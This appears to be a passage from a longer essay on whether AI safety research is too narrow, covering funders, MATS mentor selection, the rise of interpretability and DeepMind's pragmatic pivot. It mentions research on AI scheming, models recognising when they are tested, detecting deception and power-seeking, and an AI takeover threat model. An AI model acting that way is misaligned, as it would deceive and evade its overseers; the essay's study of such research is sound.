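Much of the field's money comes from a few donors, so a belief they share can affect many projects at once. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", according to Transformer. *AI safety undervalues founders* mentions an influential 2022 memo arguing that building a mass movement would lower the field's quality. If most funders accept an argument like that, fewer new organisations start, though new agendas often need them.

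Funders who agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about what to do. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators were sharply divided over AI Safety Camp in 2025. A surge of funding for one approach also does not prove that funders made it popular, because researchers and funders may both have noticed the same promising results. Hendrycks's explanation is an opinion about other people's motives, and he runs an organisation with its own priorities.

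The last part of the cycle is who reads the work. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four ways the field develops and spreads its concepts: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Community-building includes career advice and web forums, so people learn what to think about through some of the same channels that bring them into the field. Transformer reports that researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often live with, date and work alongside one another. When David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at conferences, one reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

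Readers who share an author's assumptions may miss the same errors the author does. According to Transformer, a 2025 paper warned that research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who studied ape language 50 years earlier. In the paper's account, a small, overlapping group of people who already expected powerful AI soon had written most of the studies, and they might see scheming too readily.

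Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is tiny, and one person coded it. Navaie says that replication is uncommon in mainstream AI too, so the result doesn't show that safety researchers are worse at this than other AI researchers.

Another reader of the Transformer essay objected that most MATS fellows publish at mainstream conferences, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has made a big effort to involve traditional academics. The reader gave no figures for the fellows, whose most common type of publication in MATS's 2024 survey was a LessWrong post. Anyone can read forum posts for free, and detailed criticism can arrive within days, but only from people who know the discussion exists and want to join it.

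### The case for concentration

A small field may be right to concentrate. In the example with Kitcher's formula, a field of 20 people should put all of them on the better method. Approaches may also need a critical mass of researchers. If each approach needs 20 people to make progress, 100 researchers spread evenly over ten approaches will make none, but the same 100 spread over four or five might. AI safety had few full-time researchers for years, so a common programme may have been the only way to make progress. This argument is weaker now that the field has more than a thousand people, though many of its subfields are still small.

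People who know each other also work faster. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that when a stranger applies, "now I have to vet you", whereas someone he already knows is much easier to take on. Researchers who trust each other can share unfinished results and ask for help without long explanations. Transformer accepts that the field needs such close collaboration, and that a tight network is unsurprising when so few people did the work for so long. But capable strangers get less consideration as a result.

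Researchers also need some common standards of evidence to check each other's work. Navaie proposes eight principles, including releasing code and data, reporting failures, and having an independent team try to break any major safety claim. A field could adopt all eight and still pursue many approaches, because agreeing on what counts as good evidence is much less restrictive than agreeing on which problems to study.

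Refine's organiser came to doubt that creating new agendas was the right aim, because someone has to work out what would solve the alignment problem, and training people to look for new directions leaves that to the next generation. Conjecture ended Refine after one cohort, partly so that the organiser could work directly on what would solve alignment.

Growth may protect unusual ideas even while their share of the field shrinks. In the mentor example, B fell to 9% of the field but grew from 20 mentors to 61, which may be enough to start an organisation or hold a workshop. In a cohort of 120 fellows, a neglected approach that gets only 5% of the places still has six people, whereas it would have had none when MATS had a single mentor. Having six people helps only if they can find jobs afterwards and if people outside their group read what they write.

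Readers of Transformer's essay disagreed about how narrow the field is. One called the criticism out of date, described the diversity of research agendas as "truly astounding", and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. Doctoral students also take problems from supervisors and depend on grant committees, so calling AI safety narrow requires a point of comparison. Another reader argued that every fast-moving field is insular, and that trying to make it less so would stop its progress.

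Others agreed with the essay. Someone who runs an AI safety programme thought the field put too much weight on quick progress within its existing paradigm and spent too little time checking its reasoning. Another wrote that a field which swaps outside legitimacy for internal agreement "gains speed and confidence and loses error detection". Transformer itself argues that research is concentrated in a few clusters when the field should be pursuing a wider range of approaches.

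How widely the field should spread its people also depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives. If it is two years away, an approach that needs five years of groundwork won't help, and the people working on it might as well move to something that could be ready in time. But if the field puts everyone on one approach and discovers after 18 months that it doesn't work, it will have only six months to try another.

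## What the evidence shows about the range of ideas

The evidence includes counts of fellows' projects, interviews with senior researchers, maps of who works with whom, and MATS's description of how it chooses mentors. Most of it covers only one year or one programme. It can show that people cluster around a topic, but it is much weaker evidence of why they do. Nobody can observe what newcomers would have worked on if AI safety had recruited them differently.

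### What fellows work on

In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg had spent months applying for short research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, and came to see each project as a bet on what will matter. Garg wanted to know which bets the field was making when it trained new researchers.

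The lists are public, so anyone can repeat this kind of count every year and see how the mix changes. But they show what programmes offer, not what people end up doing, and some projects attract far more applicants than others. Entries also differ in size. MATS's megastream is a single stream, although dozens of researchers pitch projects in it, whereas SPAR listed 137 separate projects for spring 2026. If every entry counts equally, SPAR will dominate the total.

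The choice of labels also matters. In one SPAR project, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of Berkeley want to find internal signs of deception and power-seeking in a model and stop the model before it acts. SPAR tags this project as alignment, mechanistic interpretability and AI control, which is research on using AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. Another SPAR project studies how governments regulate explosives and the ingredients of illegal drugs, to learn how companies should screen orders for synthetic DNA. These two projects would be separated under any sensible set of labels, but many pairs are harder to separate.

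The way topics are divided can greatly change how diverse a field appears, as an invented example shows. One common measure of diversity is the effective number of topics, which is 1 divided by the chance that two projects picked at random (possibly the same one twice) are on the same topic. Suppose a programme has 100 projects, with 50 on interpretability and 10 on each of five other topics. The chance of a match is 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30, so the programme has about 3.3 effective topics. If someone else divides interpretability into five approaches with 10 projects each, the chance of a match falls to 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, and the same programme has 10 effective topics. A critic and a defender of the field could therefore get different figures from the same list of projects without either making an error.

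An older figure from MATS is easier to interpret. In winter 2023–24, 52% of fellows' final presentations featured interpretability research. MATS thought this was too much, and planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to support mentors in governance.

MATS's 23 mentors that winter were a varied group, including Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, and David Dalrymple, who wants formal guarantees that AI systems are safe. But they didn't all get the same number of fellows. MATS said it might give an experienced mentor four places before giving a newer one any, so a varied list of mentors could still produce a cohort concentrated in a few research areas.

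This is good evidence of concentration, but only in one cohort nearly three years ago. MATS now covers more subjects, such as policy and biosecurity. Most applicants in summer 2026 still chose the empirical track, but their choice of track is weak evidence of how many different questions they wanted to study.

### Why interpretability became popular

Mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. Dan Hendrycks blames this growth on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them.

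Anthropic's leaders have promoted interpretability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called working out how models think a task of "overriding importance". But his history of the subject gives some support to a different explanation, that interpretability began as an unfashionable idea that a few people pursued anyway. In his account, most people assumed for decades that nobody could understand the inside of a neural network, and Chris Olah was one of the first to try systematically. Amodei admits that what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic colours his view of this history.

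Students may have influenced their supervisors' choice of topic. Transformer reports that demand for advisers led some academics in language processing to take up mechanistic interpretability. This reverses the usual argument about narrowing, in which newcomers pick up their mentors' interests. It could narrow a field just as much, but choosing more varied mentors wouldn't prevent it if they then changed topic to attract students.

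Interpretability is also unusually easy to start. Beginners can learn from plenty of free teaching materials, including ARENA's, and can run useful experiments on a small model and see the results quickly. This suits a three-month fellowship, so interpretability might have become popular among fellows even if no funder had preferred it.

Early-career researchers also have more places to go next. Goodfire, an interpretability company, launched a fellowship for early- and mid-career researchers and engineers, and exceptional fellows may be offered a full-time research job.

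Some selection happens before a fellowship starts. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asks applicants to his stream to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, trying to make progress on an interpretability problem of their choice. He welcomes people from any background, and his past fellows include professors, start-up founders and undergraduates new to the subject, but all of them had to do some interpretability research to get in.

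All these explanations predict that interpretability would grow, so its growth doesn't favour any of them. Hendrycks's case would be stronger if interpretability had grown mainly where Anthropic or its associated funders had influence. The account of academics following their students suggests that at least some of the growth had another cause.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to recover in detail how a network works (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team now starts with problems whose solutions would help make AGI go well, and chooses those it is particularly well placed to solve. It measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real goal. Much of the work under this approach isn't mechanistic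 interpretability.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports the change with an example from Anthropic, where researchers were studying evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Simple steering, which changes a model's behaviour by directly adjusting its internal activity, worked better than more complex methods. If simple tools are often enough, there is less reason to spend years seeking a complete understanding. Wiblin reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is "probably dead".

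The team had also published negative results from an earlier attempt to use sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into many separate features, in the hope that people can understand each one. Sparse autoencoders were among the most popular tools in the subject.

This looks more like a correction than a change of fashion. The researchers tried a popular method on useful tasks, reported that it did badly, and changed their plans, even though several of them had built their reputations on interpretability. They also gave reasons that other researchers could check. The change still took years, and many newcomers trained in the method during that time, although their skills are useful for the new work too.

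The retreat could also become a fashion. Nanda and colleagues call on other interpretability researchers, in companies and universities, to join them. At least three of the eight people who wrote the post also train newcomers: Nanda and Arthur Conmy at MATS, and Callum McDougall through ARENA. A change in the team's views can therefore reach hundreds of newcomers within a year. That is useful if the team is right, but a mistake would spread just as quickly.

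Not everyone has followed, and an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, speaking personally rather than for the team, has defended the ambitious version of interpretability. One reader welcomed the split, arguing that the field learns more if two companies try different approaches and both publish their results. Others doubted that the ambitious goal was achievable, and one asked what it would make possible.

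A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to judging research by its expected usefulness, arguing that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will help. The commenter said that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might produce results within ten years. The argument is weaker if dangerous AI will arrive within ten years. It is also easy to misuse, since people can use it to defend research that never leads anywhere. But it is a good reason for at least some researchers to continue with the ambitious version of interpretability.

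Interpretability has so far gone from heavy concentration to open disagreement among its leading researchers. Zollman's models suggest that this kind of disagreement is useful if it lasts long enough for researchers to test both approaches. How long it lasts depends partly on the next few cohorts. If nearly all of their members choose the pragmatic approach because the best-known mentors do, the ambitious approach may run out of people before anyone has tested it fairly.

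### What senior researchers believe

Researchers who use the same methods may still disagree about what AI will be like or how it could cause harm. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts on behalf of the non-profit FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what might prevent one and what mistakes the field had made. McLean also asked interviewees to give their own views instead of deferring to other people's.

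McLean found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected. The table shows how many interviewees took each side on three questions. The rest didn't take a clear position or didn't discuss the subject.

| View | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will broadly resemble language models like GPT-4 | 7 | 4 |
| An AI with the wrong goals could take over and cause a catastrophe | 7, to some degree | 2 |
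| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |

The first view matters most for the range of ideas, because so many safety methods depend on it. If human-level AI works very differently from a language model, several methods that look independent could fail together. Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, pointed out that people have made this kind of mistake before. During the excitement over AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, many expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble it. Adam Gleave thought that developers might run out of training data before language models reached human level.

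Two of the seven who expected future AI to be something like a language model said it made sense to concentrate on these models even if that guess was wrong, because researchers can run experiments on them now and can't run any on a kind of AI that nobody has invented. This is a sensible reason for a whole field to share an assumption, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

The interviewees also disagreed about the kind of disaster to expect. Some worried less about a takeover than about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Despite these differences, the research they were most excited about fell into three familiar areas: mechanistic interpretability, governance, and tests of models' behaviour that don't look inside them.

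When McLean asked about the field's mistakes, the most common answers included insularity and a lack of independent thought. Other common answers were that the field relied too much on theoretical arguments, supported the leading AI companies, and neglected policy. Respondents didn't agree on which mistake mattered most. These are insiders' impressions, but they show that people within the field, and not only its opponents, complain about its narrowness.

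McLean chose interviewees partly for their diversity of opinion, so they probably disagreed more than a random group would. But the sample probably also missed some disagreement, because everyone in it accepted to some extent that AI is an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised MIRI. McLean warns readers not to treat the results as a scientific survey.

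The interviews are also nearly three years old and were mostly with established researchers, so they can't show whether people who have come through fellowships since then have a narrower range of beliefs. Someone could find out by asking recent fellows the same questions, and again a few years later.

### Is AI safety a single community?

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton describe a much more unified field. In their 2024 study of its epistemic culture, they argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

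Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows debates on online forums. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Eventually the student realises that this one community has influenced most of their major decisions. Ahmed and colleagues say this resembles a real path into the field, and it closely matches the cycle that critics of recruitment describe.

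Studying the channels through which a community spreads its ideas, such as forums and prize competitions, is a good way to learn how it sustains itself. But this method poorly measures how much of the field belongs to that community, because a government scientist who never reads the forums would hardly appear. The study also mostly leaves out parallel groups such as AI ethics, so it can't show that AI safety is more close-knit than they are.

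The findings don't really contradict McLean's. Economists share methods and many values but still disagree about what will happen to the economy. AI safety researchers could likewise belong to one community and read the same forums but disagree about how AI will develop. More worryingly, they may disagree freely about the questions their community discusses while hardly noticing others.

That makes contact with outsiders important. Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics, which suggests such contact is limited, but the figure means little without the relative sizes of the two fields. If researchers chose collaborators at random, 50% of pairs would be within one field when the fields had equal numbers of authors (0.5² + 0.5²), and 82% would be when one field had nine times as many as the other (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers also tend to work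 with people who study the same problem, which is often sensible.

Their finding that a handful of authors account for much of the contact is more informative. If a few of those people changed jobs or lost interest, the fields could drift further apart, while a few more people who know both fields could make a noticeable difference. But co-authorship misses other kinds of influence, such as when a safety researcher changes an experiment because of ethics papers they have read. The pattern also doesn't show that training programmes caused the separation.

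### How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS has more influence over newcomers' topics than any other fellowship, much of it through its choice of mentors. When it explained how it chose them for winter 2023–24, it said it wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", some of which might succeed even if others failed.

MATS considered six questions about each potential mentor:

1. How much would supporting the mentor's agenda reduce catastrophic risk?
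2. What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
3. Could the agenda open up a new way of thinking about the problem?
4. How much experience of research and mentoring does the person have?
5. What would they do with their time otherwise?
6. How would supporting them affect the field's ideas and people?

The second and fourth questions favour established people and approaches, while the third favours unusual ones. The last two are meant to correct for what other institutions already provide, so a mentor who can easily recruit students through a university might get lower priority. MATS also recognised that a mentor's value depends on which other mentors it has chosen. A tenth mentor in interpretability may add less than the first in a neglected area, even if the tenth is the better researcher.

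MATS knew that it could steer the field by accident. It had about 60 fellows at the time and estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, so one cohort equaled about 12% of the field. The 120 fellows it planned for summer 2026 would equal about 20% of McAleese's 2025 figure for technical staff, though not all of the fellows do technical work. A mistake in choosing mentors therefore affects more people now than it did then.

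MATS has also become more selective about mentors, accepting every potential mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. The range of topics now depends largely on MATS's judgement, not just on who volunteers, which could make it wider or narrower. Ryan Kidd says MATS uses a measure of research diversity when it selects mentors, but didn't explain how it works.

Kidd credits this measure with increasing the number of strong connectors, the researchers who open new agendas, even though their share of each cohort seems to have fallen. He thinks the share fell because mentors and their agendas have become more experimental and less theoretical. His critic thought mentors were responding to employers, since the best-funded organisations mainly want people who are good at machine learning. Both could be right. In either case, the theoretical side of the field would be growing more slowly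 than the rest, like the less common approach in the invented example of 80 and 20 mentors.

Even when topics vary, people may study them in similar ways. After looking at the posters at the end of a recent programme, one MATS mentor thought that a large majority of the projects had settled for fairly shallow investigations. In their own first internship in the field, in 2017, the mentor mostly sat and thought for three months and produced a few blog posts. Fellows now have a strong incentive to produce something employers can easily judge, even when their mentor would prefer them to think. The mentor had started choosing people who seemed happy to spend the whole programme thinking.

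An applicant with no technical background had the opposite problem. They wanted to think and write about intelligence until they had a thesis worth pursuing, but most mentors seemed to want help testing a specific hypothesis. These are only two people's impressions, and MATS's poster sessions don't show what fellows do in an extension. Still, the two impressions suggest that measuring topics alone would miss part of the problem.

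### Newcomers from other backgrounds

Some programmes recruit people from outside computer science, as Levine does with mathematicians. ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* describes a fellow with a doctorate in psychology who studies how AI systems make things up, manipulate people and misbehave strategically. The fellow draws on research into theory of mind (how people work out what others are thinking) and apophenia (seeing patterns where there are none). The fellow's background has led to a different method, which is how recruiting from other subjects is supposed to help.

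Fellows from different fields don't always bring ideas from those fields into their research. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) says its fellows came from a variety of professions and academic disciplines. Some extended their previous work, while others moved into "entirely new intellectual territory". A lawyer who spends a fellowship learning to run standard tests on language models, for example, might contribute very little legal knowledge.

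The data on gender and race are even more limited. The apparently internal analysis of MATS applicants found no dramatic change in how applicants of different genders fared when MATS centralised its selection in summer 2026. The applicant pool grew from 878 people in winter 2025 to 2,210 in summer 2026, and slowly became more diverse. Many applicants' race was missing from the records, and some groups were too small to compare reliably.

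Even a large change in a small group's acceptance rate would be hard to detect. Suppose three of 60 applicants from one group become fellows one year and six of 60 the next. The group's acceptance rate has doubled, but this could easily be chance. Stable rates also don't show that selection is fair, and they leave out everyone who decided not to apply. Acceptance rates are evidence about whether people get a fair chance to enter the field, not about its range of ideas.

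### Did recruitment cause the concentration?

MATS's 52% is the clearest sign in this evidence of concentration on a single topic. The studies of the field's community and collaborations show that its people are closely connected, which doesn't necessarily mean they work on the same topic. None of them compares newcomers who went through a programme with similar people who didn't, so none can show that recruitment caused the clustering.

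Some direct evidence supports parts of the proposed cycle. MATS said in its account of the winter 2023–24 programme that its funding depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the programme's mentors, and that its funding limited the number of fellows. A funder's taste in research can therefore affect how many newcomers get trained. MATS didn't say it had ever turned down a mentor for this reason, but an organisation that relies on donors has an incentive to choose mentors its donors will like.

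Asked what they would have done without MATS, about 24% of the same cohort said they would have done alignment research on their own, another 13% said they would have done it with a mentor, and 21% said they would have worked at a technology company on something else. One fellow expected to have done similar research with less help, so MATS probably had little effect on that person's choice of topic. Another would have worked on a university project less relevant to alignment, so MATS seems to have changed what that person studied. The survey didn't cover which alignment topics people would have chosen without MATS, so it can't show whether the program narrowed the range of ideas.

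MATS may have the data for a better test. That winter it lacked the money to admit as many fellows as its mentors wanted. The applicants whom mentors would have taken with another place make a good comparison group, since they had similar interests and passed much the same selection. Suppose that two years later, 60% of the fellows from interpretability streams still worked on interpretability, compared with 50% of the applicants those mentors had wanted but couldn't take. The programme would then account for about 10 percentage points, and the other 50 would reflect what people wanted to study before they arrived.

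Even that would miss the effect of earlier steps. Someone who first heard about AI safety through a course built around interpretability, and then spent 12 hours on an interpretability problem to apply, may have settled on the topic long before MATS made its decision. To measure that effect, researchers would have to ask people before their first course what they want to work on, then follow them over time.
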